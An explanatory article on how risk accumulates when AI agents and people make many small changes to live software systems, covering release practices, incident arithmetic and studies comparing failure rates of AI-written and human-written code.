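# Cumulative risk from many small autonomous changes to production systems

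## What is a production change, and how is one made safely?

A production system is the live software that users depend on, together with its settings, its data and the machines that run it. Examples include a bank's payment service and a clinic's booking page. Engineers call the live system "production" to distinguish it from the copies they use for building and testing. A change is any alteration to a production system, whether it replaces ten thousand lines of code or a single number.

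Most changes do no harm, but a few cause an incident, an unplanned loss or worsening of service that needs a response. After a serious incident, the engineers usually write a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what repairs follow. Much of the public knowledge of how changes go wrong comes from the postmortems that some companies publish.

Until recently, people wrote nearly all changes, but AI agents now write a large share. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that can read and edit code, run commands and work for hours with little supervision. An autonomous change is one that an agent writes and that goes live without a person deciding on that specific change. Most of the safeguards it passes through were designed by engineers to check each other's work.

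### The path of one small change

An online shop's checkout, for example, might use a separate payment service to charge customers' cards. The checkout stops waiting for a response after two seconds, a limit called a timeout. On busy evenings the payment service sometimes needs three seconds, so customers see an error even though nothing has broken. The obvious fix is to raise the timeout to five seconds by editing one number.

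The author, whether a person or an agent, edits a separate copy of the code and submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change and why. A one-line change is unusually small. DX, a company that measures software teams, reports in *AI in engineering* (2026) that the average pull request in its data is 72 lines, up from 42.

Automated tests run next. Each test gives the code a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Here the tests would confirm that the checkout still completes an order. They would probably not confirm much about the new five-second timeout, because test suites usually replace the real payment service with a stand-in that answers at once, so the timeout is never reached. A test covers a situation that somebody thought of, and writing more tests does not automatically help. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey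 of research on coding agents, describes an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to whether they solved the task. Other tools scan the pull request for known security holes and for passwords left in the code.

The change then goes to code review, where someone other than the author reads it and approves it or asks for more work. At Google, according to Bhati, an author spends about an hour of active effort on the average change between sending it out and submitting the final version. The reviewer often adds knowledge that the pull request does not contain. A reviewer who knows the shop might remember that every waiting checkout occupies one of a fixed number of connections, so longer waits use them up sooner, and ask whether five seconds is too long.

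Once the reviewer approves the change, the author merges it, adding it to the main copy of the code that the whole team works from. Customers see no difference until deployment, which installs the new version on the live machines. Even then, the new behaviour can stay off if the team has put it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of deployed code on or off without another deployment.

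Careful teams deploy a change in stages to limit its blast radius, which is how much of the system or how many users one failure can reach. They begin with a canary release, giving the change to a small share of machines or users and comparing those with the rest, by eye or by statistics. The soak time is how long the team watches each stage before the change spreads further, and it varies widely between companies. *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), compares several. Amazon starts on one machine, moves to a small region and then to larger ones, and takes most of a week to reach them all. Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, steps through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users at six hours a stage, so a change reaches everyone in a day.

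If the canary machines look healthy, the timeout change goes to full release. If errors rise, the team does a rollback, which returns the live system to its earlier version. A revert is a new change that removes the old one from the code. Teams normally roll back first to stop the damage, then revert so that the next deployment does not bring the fault back.

Rollbacks are routine at companies that deploy often. Paddo reports that the payments company Stripe deployed its payment interfaces 5,978 times in one year, and that its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments for failing checks. That is an average of about three rollbacks for every sixteen deployments a day. Stripe has not said how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. A rollback also can't reverse some effects of a deployment, such as emails already sent or money already taken from customers.

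### Changes that are not code

Many teams keep values like this timeout in configuration, a set of settings that the running software reads, so that someone can adjust them without a deployment. An engineer can change the 2 to a 5, and every machine may pick up the new value within seconds. This affects customers in the same way as changing the value in code, but it may not have been reviewed, tested or tried on a canary first.

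Access permissions often work this way too, as do the data files that software loads while it runs. Engineers need this fast path during an incident, when they have to switch off a failing feature or block an attack immediately and can't wait a week for a setting to spread. But people also use it on ordinary days. paddo observes that the quickest ways to alter a live system are usually outside the code pipeline, where more people can make changes and fewer people review them.

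On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage of nearly six hours that began with a change to database permissions. The new permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which made a data file too large for the program that received it, and the program crashed. Nobody had edited that program, but it contained a latent defect, which is a fault in a live system that has no effect until some condition triggers it. The trigger was the oversized file, which reached the program by a route that code review did not cover.

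In a product that contains a language model, the prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. Rewording it is also a production change, because it alters the product for everybody. In April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which made the agent's code worse, although Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and its evaluations had shown no decline. Anthropic has since promised to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for such changes. These steps were already standard for code elsewhere, but paddo thinks most teams still put their prompts through none of them.

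### Degrees of autonomy

How much an AI decides for itself varies a good deal, and the timeout can serve as the example again.

1. **AI suggests.** An engineer is editing the file, and a coding assistant proposes the new value. The engineer accepts it or types something else.
2. **AI writes, a person approves.** An agent notices the errors, finds the timeout, edits it and opens a pull request. An engineer reads the request and approves it.
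3. **AI writes, automated checks approve.** The agent opens the same pull request, the tests pass, perhaps a second AI model reviews the edit, and the change merges and deploys.
4. **AI acts directly on the live system.** The agent has access to the configuration of the running shop and sets the timeout to five seconds at nine in the evening, while the errors are happening.

Only the last two produce autonomous changes. In the third, the pull request, the tests and the canary can all remain in place, but a person no longer makes the decision. Bhati points out that when one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear how much independent evidence anyone has that the change is sound. The fourth also removes most of the path. Ordinary automation worked this way long before language models, rewriting settings on live systems with nobody watching. In October 2025, two copies of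 one such program, working on the same internet address records, set off a major outage at Amazon's cloud division.

### How common each degree is

The public figures are counts of lines of code, pull requests or deployments, and are easy to mistake for counts of autonomous changes.

The figures for lines of code are the highest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers still have to approve that code, which places it in the second degree. The share across the whole industry remains unmeasured, but among the companies that DX tracks, about half of merged code now comes from AI. Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude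 Code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

The figure is lower for pull requests on GitHub, the largest public host of code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined the 1,805 newest public pull requests in its early November edition and found a visible sign of an agent on 21%. The December edition (Amplifying, 2026) found one on 17.8% of 1,990. Each edition samples only the newest pull requests at that moment, so the drop means little. Both figures leave out agents that leave no visible sign, and neither shows whether a person read the pull request before merging it.

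Vercel announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from fewer than 3% six months earlier. This is good evidence about who starts deployments, but weak evidence about who decides that users should get them. Vercel's total of around six million deployments a day includes previews, which are temporary copies of a website that let someone look at a change before it goes live, and agents create a great many of them. An engineer may also have asked for the work and checked the preview, so the figure does not show that half of all releases run without people.

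*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on the model of that name, finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved. The finding comes from one laboratory with an unusual amount of AI available, and ordinary companies may be quite different.

The closest broad measurement of changes that merge on automated approval is indirect. According to paddo, Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering data, found in records covering 22,000 developers that changes merging with no review at all had risen by 31.3%. That is a growth rate without a starting level, and some of those changes will have had human authors. No comparable public count seems to exist for agents that act directly on live systems, even though their changes go through the fewest checks.

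Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated, according to Bhati's summary, that autonomous agents raise the number of commits (individual saved edits to a body of code) by 180%, but the number of releases to users by only 30%. Review, integration and testing absorb much of the difference, which is reassuring up to a point. But if most of the extra commits do end up in a release, each release contains about twice as many as before, and the team monitoring it has to watch all of them take effect together.

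### Every change checked, and the sum unchecked

Suppose that in the week when the shop raises its timeout, a second agent increases the number of times the checkout retries a failed payment from one to three. This change is also sensible and passes its tests. Before that week, a checkout could hold a connection for at most four seconds, with two attempts of two seconds each. The longer timeout alone would raise that limit to ten seconds, and the extra retries alone would raise it to eight, but together they raise it to twenty. The next time the payment service slows down, waiting checkouts may take up every connection and leave the shop unable to sell anything.

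Neither change contains a mistake that a reviewer could point to. When a few people make all the changes, one of them may notice how they interact, because the person who approved the timeout on Monday also sees the retry setting on Thursday. No rule requires this; it happens because people remember roughly how the system works. That becomes harder as the number of changes grows. InfoQ reports that Anthropic, in describing how it reviews Claude Code, claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The same team describes a single pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night.

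Cumulative risk is the expected harm from all the changes made over a period, including harm that arises only when changes combine. Tests, review and canary releases mostly judge one change, or one batch, at a time, so every change can pass its own check without anyone checking the cumulative risk.

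## How does risk add up over many small changes?

The simplest way to estimate cumulative risk is to assume that each change independently has the same small chance, p, of causing an incident. Each change then adds p to the expected number of incidents, so n changes cause np incidents on average. If p is 0.1%, for example, 1,000 changes cause an average of one incident.

With an average of one incident per 1,000 changes, some runs of 1,000 will have none and others will have two or three. If each change has probability p of causing an incident, it does no harm with probability 1 − p. If the changes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on another, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of no incidents in n changes is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 changes at 0.1% each, that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

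| Changes, each with a 0.1% risk | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

After a few thousand changes, the chance of at least one incident is so close to 100% that it is of little use to a team, but the expected number of incidents keeps growing. A team that goes from 3,000 changes a month to 10,000 was already almost certain to have an incident each month, but it can now expect ten instead of three.

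Only the second formula assumes that failures are independent. The expected number of incidents is still np when failures are correlated, because expected values add up either way. Correlation makes incidents cluster, so there are more quiet months and some very bad ones. If p differs between changes, a team can add up the individual probabilities to get the expected number.

### When the safer changes cause more incidents

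Suppose a company makes two kinds of change. Engineers make 100 changes a day to the payment code, and one in 1,000 causes an incident. Agents make 15,000 changes a day to less delicate things, such as page text and log messages, and one in 50,000 causes an incident. The payment changes cause 0.1 incidents a day, or one every ten days. The agents' changes cause 0.3 a day, or one every three or four days. Each agent change is a fiftieth as likely to cause an incident, but there are 150 times as many of them, so together they cause three times as many incidents.

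The agents would need a rate of one in 150,000 to do no more harm than the payment changes. The total expected harm stays level only if the risk per change falls by the same factor as the number of changes rises. After an eightfold rise in code per engineer, like Anthropic's, the risk per line would have to fall by seven-eighths to keep the expected number of incidents the same.

The numbers in the comparison are invented, and a real company would struggle to confirm the agents' rate of one incident in 50,000 changes, because telling it from one in 20,000 takes a very long record without incidents. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the agents' 15,000 daily changes would cause 0.75 incidents a day instead of 0.3, even though the difference in risk for any single change is tiny.

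### When a few outages do most of the damage

The comparison so far counts all incidents equally, whether they misspell a heading or stop all sales. The expected loss is the number of incidents times their average cost, so changes that cause more incidents can still lose less money. If a payment incident costs $100,000 and a page-text incident costs $5,000, the payment changes lose the company an average of $10,000 a day, and the agents' page-text changes lose $1,500.

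But averages like these are unreliable when a few outages are very expensive. At 0.3 a day, the agents' changes cause about 110 incidents a year. Suppose that 109 of them cost $5,000 each, while the last one breaks something that every page loads and costs $10 million. The year's loss is then about $10.5 million, or nearly $29,000 a day, and the one outage accounts for 95% of it. Halving the number of small incidents would reduce the team's losses by less than 3%. The team also couldn't learn much from a quarter without a large outage, because almost four quarters in five would have none even if such outages came once a year on average.

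Small changes can cause large losses. Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, cite a 1983 case in which changing one character in a line of code cost a company $1.6 billion. Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, describe a failure at OANDA, a currency-trading company, that lost a significant amount of money within seconds. OANDA's automated tests had found the fault, but people had stopped paying attention to them because they produced so many false alarms. These two cases show that the size of a change can't be used to measure the damage it can do, but they don't establish how losses are distributed across ordinary outages.

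### Counting pairs

The expected number np also leaves out harm that changes cause only in combination, such as the outage that could result from the shop's longer timeout and extra retries.

Each of n changes can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If 20 changes go live in the same window, before anyone has watched them run together, they make 190 pairs. If 200 do, they make 19,900, about 105 times as many.

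So even a tiny risk per pair eventually matters. The table below assumes that each change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident alone, and each pair has a one in 100,000 chance of causing one together.

| Changes in the window | Pairs | Expected incidents from single changes | Expected incidents from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 2 | 20 |

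At 20 changes per window, a team could ignore incidents caused by pairs of changes. At 200, pairs cause as many incidents as single changes do, and at 2,000 they cause ten times as many as single changes. A team used to 20 changes per window would not see this coming, because at that rate pairs cause an incident only about once in 500 windows.

AI agents already produce changes that overlap in time. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and found 580,913 pairs that were open in the same project at the same time. Ten of the 2,807 projects contained 91.4% of those pairs. Such concentration is to be expected when the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pull requests.

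They then tried merging a sample of the pairs, taking no more than one of each type from any project. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs written by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs written by two different agents. Often both had edited the same lines, but in about a quarter of the conflicts one pull request had changed a file that the other had deleted.

These rates are much too high to use as the risk of an incident. Git, the tool most teams use to store and merge code, won't combine such edits until someone resolves the conflict, so they mostly waste time. The greater threat to users comes from pairs that git merges without reporting a conflict. Sometimes the merged code then fails to build, for instance when one change adds a required input to a function and another calls the function without it. The worst case is code that builds but behaves wrongly, as the shop's checkout would. Xu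 and colleagues didn't measure either kind of failure, and there seems to be no public estimate of the risk per pair on live systems.

### Why most pairs are harmless

Two changes can affect each other only through something they share, such as a line of code, a database table or a limited pool of connections. A spelling correction on the help page and a faster way to load images share nothing of that sort. *ConE* (2021) reports that a Microsoft tool that looks for risky overlaps between pull requests gave 775 warnings across 26,000 pull requests, or about three per hundred. The tool's designers filtered out weak signals to avoid annoying people, so the true number of overlaps was higher, but the warning rate is still far below what we would expect if every pair of changes were dangerous.

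Modular design reduces the number of pairs of changes that can interact. The team divides the system into components that communicate only through defined requests, so a change inside one component should not affect the others. Humble's practical test, in *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?*, is whether engineers can test or deploy a component on its own, with stand-ins for everything it depends on. If 200 changes fall evenly across ten such components, each component has 20 changes and 190 pairs, which reduces the total from 19,900 pairs to 1,900.

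In practice the reduction is smaller, because changes tend to gather in a few busy places. If 100 of the 200 changes land in one component, that component alone has 4,950 pairs. *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) reports that files needed more late fixes when more developers had edited them for a release, and also when developers had changed them more often. Files with more developers also tend to change more often, so the data can't separate the two effects, but both fit the idea that heavily edited code is riskier.

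Components also still share networks, databases and settings. Savor and colleagues report that Facebook's release engineers watched for cases where two teams needed opposite values of the same setting and neither had noticed. Real separation takes a lot of work to build. Amazon spent four years reorganising its main platform into independent services, and Humble warns that many systems described as service-based still lack this separation.

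A company can instead test changes in combination before merging them. Uber does this with a queue that runs trial builds of waiting changes. *CI at Scale* (2025) explains that merging quickly without breaking the main copy of the code gets harder as the codebase grows and more people submit changes at once. Across Uber's largest codebases, the queue abandoned an estimated 40% to 65% of builds before they finished, and small changes often waited behind large ones. Such a queue also catches only the interactions that a test can trigger.

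### The case for small, frequent changes

Many experienced engineers recommend frequent, small releases, even though the way risk adds up seems to be a reason to make fewer changes. *Continuous Delivery* (Humble and Farley, 2010) helped to popularise keeping software ready to release at any time and releasing it in small steps. According to Abseil, the site that hosts Google's book on software engineering, slowing down releases improves stability only for a short time. Work continues during the delay, so the next release is larger.

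Large releases are hard to repair. If 1,000 changes go live together and the site breaks, any of them could be the cause, and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one. When a single change breaks the site, the cause is usually obvious and its author still remembers the code. Frequent releases also push teams to automate. An article in Communications of the ACM describes staff who were shocked by a plan to release every month, because a release had always meant a month of misery. After automating the work, they could test the latest code and give it to beta testers in less than an hour.

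OANDA allows an unusually direct comparison because it released the same software in two ways. It updated its own trading system continuously, but the large banks it supplied refused continuous updates, so each release to them contained thousands of changes. Savor and colleagues, some of whom worked at OANDA, recall that failures in those releases were much harder to trace, that developers had long since moved on to newer versions, and that customers lived with irritating bugs for months. These are the recollections of people who favoured continuous updates.

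The technical publisher O'Reilly points to *Accelerate*, a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim that draws on several years of surveys of software teams. Humble cites four years of data in which the best teams both released more often and had more stable systems. This correlation doesn't prove that frequent release made the systems stable, since a team with excellent tests can release often and will also break less. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent change is dangerous in itself.

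### Splitting work and adding work

*Four Principles of Low-Risk Software Releases* (2012) claims that continuous deployment reduces the risk of any individual release. This doesn't establish whether total risk falls, because the number of releases also rises.

Smaller changes are less risky individually, but risk falls more slowly than size, so making changes smaller does not necessarily lower the total risk. In the telephone-switch software that Purushothaman and Perry studied, under 4% of one-line changes introduced an error, compared with nearly half of changes of more than 500 lines. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents' unmerged pull requests. About 9.9% of those changing around two lines conflicted with the main code, compared with nearly 30% of those changing around 25 lines. At those rates, a dozen two-line pull requests would produce an average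 of 1.2 conflicts in total, and a single 25-line one would produce 0.3. This comparison is too crude to count against splitting, because twelve pieces of one job differ from twelve unrelated jobs and a two-line conflict is easier to resolve.

Facebook came close to testing this when it went from releasing its Android app every four weeks to every two and then every week, so that each release carried a smaller portion of the work. Rossi and colleagues found no effect on the crash rate and no trend in the number of release-blocking problems per day. They concluded that the gains in quality came from the testing and automation that the shorter cycle forced Facebook to build, not from continuous deployment itself.

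So the main benefit of splitting is probably that each incident is less severe. Suppose a team ships a week's work in one release, with a 30% chance of an incident that takes ten hours to fix. Its expected downtime is three hours a week. It then splits the same work into 20 releases, each with a 2% chance of an incident that takes half an hour to fix. The team now averages 0.4 incidents a week instead of 0.3, but its expected downtime falls to twelve minutes.

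If agents multiply the team's work by ten, 200 releases a week at the same 2% failure rate cause an average of four incidents and two hours of downtime. At 300 releases, downtime is back to three hours. Splitting the work into small releases is still the right choice, since putting ten or fifteen times the work into one weekly release would be far worse, but total downtime grows with the number of releases.

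Splitting existing work and adding new work also affect pairs of changes differently. Splitting 20 changes into 200 pieces raises the number of pairs from 190 to 19,900, but the average risk per pair falls because the finished code and the ways its parts can interfere stay the same. If the additional 180 changes are new work, they add new interactions.

The strongest evidence that a company can add work safely also comes from Facebook. Its development staff grew twentyfold from 2008 to 2014, and Savor and colleagues report that the number of critical failures stayed almost constant as deployments increased. Low-priority failures rose in proportion to deployments, by about six for every 1,000 extra deployments a month. Critical failures rose by only 0.4 per 1,000, so 10,000 extra deployments a month would mean four more critical failures. The risk of a critical failure per deployment must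 have fallen a great deal.

But Facebook added people along with the changes. Each developer's code output stayed roughly level, at an average of 3.5 updates a week, and each developer tested those updates and was responsible for them if they failed. Automation also meant that the release engineering team didn't need to grow. An agent that multiplies one engineer's output adds changes without adding anyone to understand them. It also removes a limit that teams rarely had to think about, the effort of writing code. Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, writes that in 2025 code became "effectively free and instant" to produce.

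Google Cloud (2025) concluded in its annual research on software teams that more changes lead to instability unless a team has strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. In separate guidance, Google Cloud recommends small batches because AI can easily generate blocks of code too large to review or test well. Even a team that always works in small batches can have more incidents each month if the number of batches grows faster than the risk per batch falls.

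## Do changes made by AI fail more often?

AI-written code tends to need more correction before release than human-written code, and in open-source projects it also needs more fixes soon afterwards. It is less clear whether each AI-written change is more likely to cause an incident. No public study seems to have tracked individual changes by known authors through to incidents on live systems. Researchers have used substitute measures instead, and their findings depend a good deal on which measure they chose.

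### What the failure rates count

The best-known measure is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause an incident or need an urgent fix. DORA, the research programme behind Google Cloud's annual survey of software teams, uses it in *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) to estimate what AI adoption costs in downtime. Harvey reports in *DORA 2025* (2025) that DORA added a fifth measure of software delivery that year, the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only because of an incident. Academic studies more often use the revert rate, because the history of a codebase usually shows when one change removes another.

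Suppose the shop's longer timeout causes an outage. The deployment that carried it counts towards the change failure rate. If the team rushes out a repair, that extra deployment counts towards the rework rate. But the revert rate rises only if the team removes the timeout change from the code, not if an engineer corrects the value with a new edit or switches the feature off with a flag. Agents make new edits easy, so a team that relies on them may revert fewer changes even if its changes fail just as often. Teams also revert some changes for reasons other than failure, such as a postponed launch.

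Change failure rate is measured per deployment, so it can also rise when a team puts more changes into each deployment, even if each change is no riskier. If a team merges 100 changes, ships them in 20 deployments and has two incidents, 10% of its deployments failed but only 2% of its changes did. If it then ships 200 changes in 20 deployments and has four incidents, its change failure rate doubles to 20% while the risk per change stays at 2%.

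Somebody also has to decide which change caused an incident. When the shop's longer timeout and extra retries together use up its connections, neither change alone is at fault. Someone tallying failures would normally attribute the Cloudflare outage to the permissions change, because it came last, and not to the older defect in the program that crashed. Where AI writes most of the recent changes, people who count this way will attribute some years-old faults to AI.

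Faults that are slow to appear distort the count in the other direction. Studies of individual changes often track each one for a month at most, so a change whose defect surfaces in the next busy season counts as a success. Most AI-written code is recent, so many of its slow faults have not had time to appear.

The hardest problem in comparing AI's failure rate with people's is that teams choose which work to give to AI. Suppose people's changes fail 1% of the time on easy tasks and 5% of the time on hard ones, while AI's changes fail 2% and 6% of the time. AI is worse at both, but if people do equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and AI gets nine easy tasks for every hard one, people's overall failure rate is 3% and AI's is 2.4%.

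Reviewers also select which changes get merged. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. The agents' pull requests were smaller, and projects merged 76.8% of them, compared with 82.8% of people's. Any study of merged code therefore leaves out the work reviewers rejected, which is a larger share of agents' output than of people's.

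Researchers could keep the choice of tasks from skewing the comparison by randomly selecting which ones to do with AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run such trials to measure developers' speed. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, METR concluded that these trials have become nearly impossible because the most enthusiastic users will no longer work without AI.

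### A survey, a vendor's records and a misplaced number

DORA's 2025 survey associated greater use of AI with higher throughput (more changes delivered in less time) but also with more instability (failed deployments and the unplanned work that follows them). Among the ten outcomes DORA compares, AI's estimated effect on instability is the second largest, after its effect on individual effectiveness. DORA's explanation for the instability is that AI produces code faster than existing pipelines and manual reviews can handle.

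The same survey associated AI with better code quality. Both findings can be true, because code that looks good to the person judging it can still make a deployment fail when it interacts with other people's code. But respondents reported their impressions, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether AI made systems less stable or teams with unstable systems turned to AI for help. Vendors' opinion surveys are even weaker evidence. O'Reilly cites one in which 132 of Anthropic's own engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity, which has little bearing on how often their changes fail.

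The 2026 report on return on investment adds no new measurement of failures. Its calculator includes a worked example in which a company's change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI, and readers can replace both numbers with their own. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), repeats those percentages and cites the same report for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request.

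That result comes from Faros AI, the engineering-data company whose figure on unreviewed changes appeared earlier. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise at 242.7%. It also reports a 57.9% increase in monthly incidents, which matches the "nearly 60 percent" in the blog post. The mix-up may have started with Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which lists the company's own results in an article about DORA's. The number therefore has only one source, a vendor that sells tools for managing AI-assisted development.

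Faros drew on two years of records from the code, task-tracking and incident systems used by the same 22,000 developers, who work in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, much less than incidents did. Companies with strong engineering practices before AI fared no better than the rest, which contradicts DORA's view that good foundations protect a team.

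Faros's incident figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request rose by 243% while monthly incidents rose by only about 60%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros found that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. If total pull requests grew at that rate, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36%. The most likely explanation is that Faros averaged percentage changes over many teams, and that different measures cover different sets of teams. Teams that start with few incidents can distort such averages. A team that goes from one incident a quarter to ten contributes a rise of 900%, even if it barely affects the overall count.

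The average pull request also grew in size by 51.3%, so a 36% rise in incidents per pull request would mean no rise per line of changed code. Faros has not yet tested whether larger pull requests explain the trend. AI use also grew throughout the two years, so the quarters with the most AI use will usually be the latest, and the comparison counts the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime as effects of AI. The published results also leave out any measure that had no statistically significant link with AI use.

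Agents acting on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in these records, so the findings concern people working with AI and provide little direct evidence about autonomous changes. It is still worrying that monthly incidents rose by more than half across a large group of companies as AI use grew. But this is much stronger evidence about total failures than about the risk of each change.

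### AI-written C++ at a very large company

In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) could tell AI-written code from human code much more precisely, because the editing tools at the company they studied recorded, byte by byte, whether a person typed the code or an AI produced it. The researchers work at Google and describe the company only as a large enterprise whose products billions of people use. They used these records to study 3.52 million changes submitted between April 2025 and April 2026, concentrating on C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. By the end of that period, AI had written most of the code in about 60% of C++ changes.

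AI-written changes had more problems than human changes before submission. Their builds failed about 1.3 times as often, and sanitizers, which check a running program for errors such as memory misuse, reported problems about 1.3 times as often. Reviewers raised 1.9 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting. After submission, however, engineers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones.

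Tran and colleagues infer that tests and reviewers catch the serious errors in time. This is plausible, but these comparisons don't adjust for size. The median AI-written change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human-written change, and larger changes break builds more often whoever writes them. The size difference also makes a lower revert rate more impressive, though engineers may hesitate to revert a large change once other code depends on it.

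The most important result for cumulative risk may be that resource use grew faster in AI-written code, which failure rates don't measure. Over the year, processor use by functions written mostly by AI grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for those written mostly by humans. Memory use grew to 1.36 times, compared with 1.25. The AI-written code used about twice as many loops and made less use of shared libraries, so it often repeated work that the company's optimised code could have done faster.

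Engineers are unlikely to revert a function because it uses slightly more memory, but thousands of such functions can use up the spare capacity a system needs at busy times, and no single deployment will look like the cause. Review doesn't seem to help much, since Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of review and the survival of inefficient code. Better instructions might help, because when the researchers told a model which kinds of inefficiency to avoid, its code drew 11.1% fewer of the relevant warnings in a test on 50 functions.

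### Fixes after the merge in open source

Open-source projects give more direct evidence about agents that write a whole change themselves. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) studied merged pull requests by five coding agents, along with people's pull requests to the same kind of popular project. The pull requests came from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by agents. *AIDev* includes code and reviews but no data on production incidents.

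For each merged change, the researchers searched the next 30 days for another change that was merged as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. They found such a candidate for 22.9% of the agents' changes. Two changes can touch the same file for unrelated reasons, so the researchers checked whether each candidate corrected the earlier work, by hand for a sample and with a language model for the rest. Only 4.5% of the agents' changes had a verified fix, so counting every candidate as a fix would have made the failure rate five times as high.

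During the period when both groups could be compared, 3.68% of agents' changes needed a verified fix, versus 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 1.10 to 2.39. It is wide because only 169 changes in the comparison had a verified fix.

The researchers did not adjust this comparison for task difficulty. Agents' pull requests were small, so agents may have gotten the easier tasks, in which case the true gap is larger. But the changes date from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. A fix in an open-source library also doesn't necessarily mean that any user had an outage. Still, this is the best evidence here on changes with little human involvement, because earlier research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues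 cite found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and estimated that AI multiplied it by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether AI caused it.

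He and colleagues found that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is only limited reassurance, because they counted the pull requests that were themselves reverts and did not trace each one to the change it removed. When output grows quickly, the share looks low because this month's reverts partly undo changes from earlier months, when fewer changes were made. They also found that AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. However, this measures who writes reverts rather than whose work needs reverting, and an engineer can usually create a revert with a click, without AI.

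Another of their tests measured follow-up bug fixes, which bear more directly on the question. In the week after an AI-authored pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. People who used AI were busier in general, and the researchers found no significant excess of fixes beyond that.

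He and colleagues' figures on bug fixes are more ambiguous. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing out old bugs or fixing new AI-written code.

The researchers also had no incident data, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The company was unusually favourable, with no limits on AI spending and many new codebases. Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and close human review became less common. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

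### Why the results disagree

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Instability that survey respondents reported | Higher with more AI use |
| Faros | Incidents in company records | Up 242.7% per pull request, up 57.9% per month |
| Tran and colleagues | Build failures and reverts | About 1.3 times and 0.9 times the human rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes within 30 days | 1.62 times the human odds |
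| He and colleagues | Reverts as a share of all pull requests | Slight fall |

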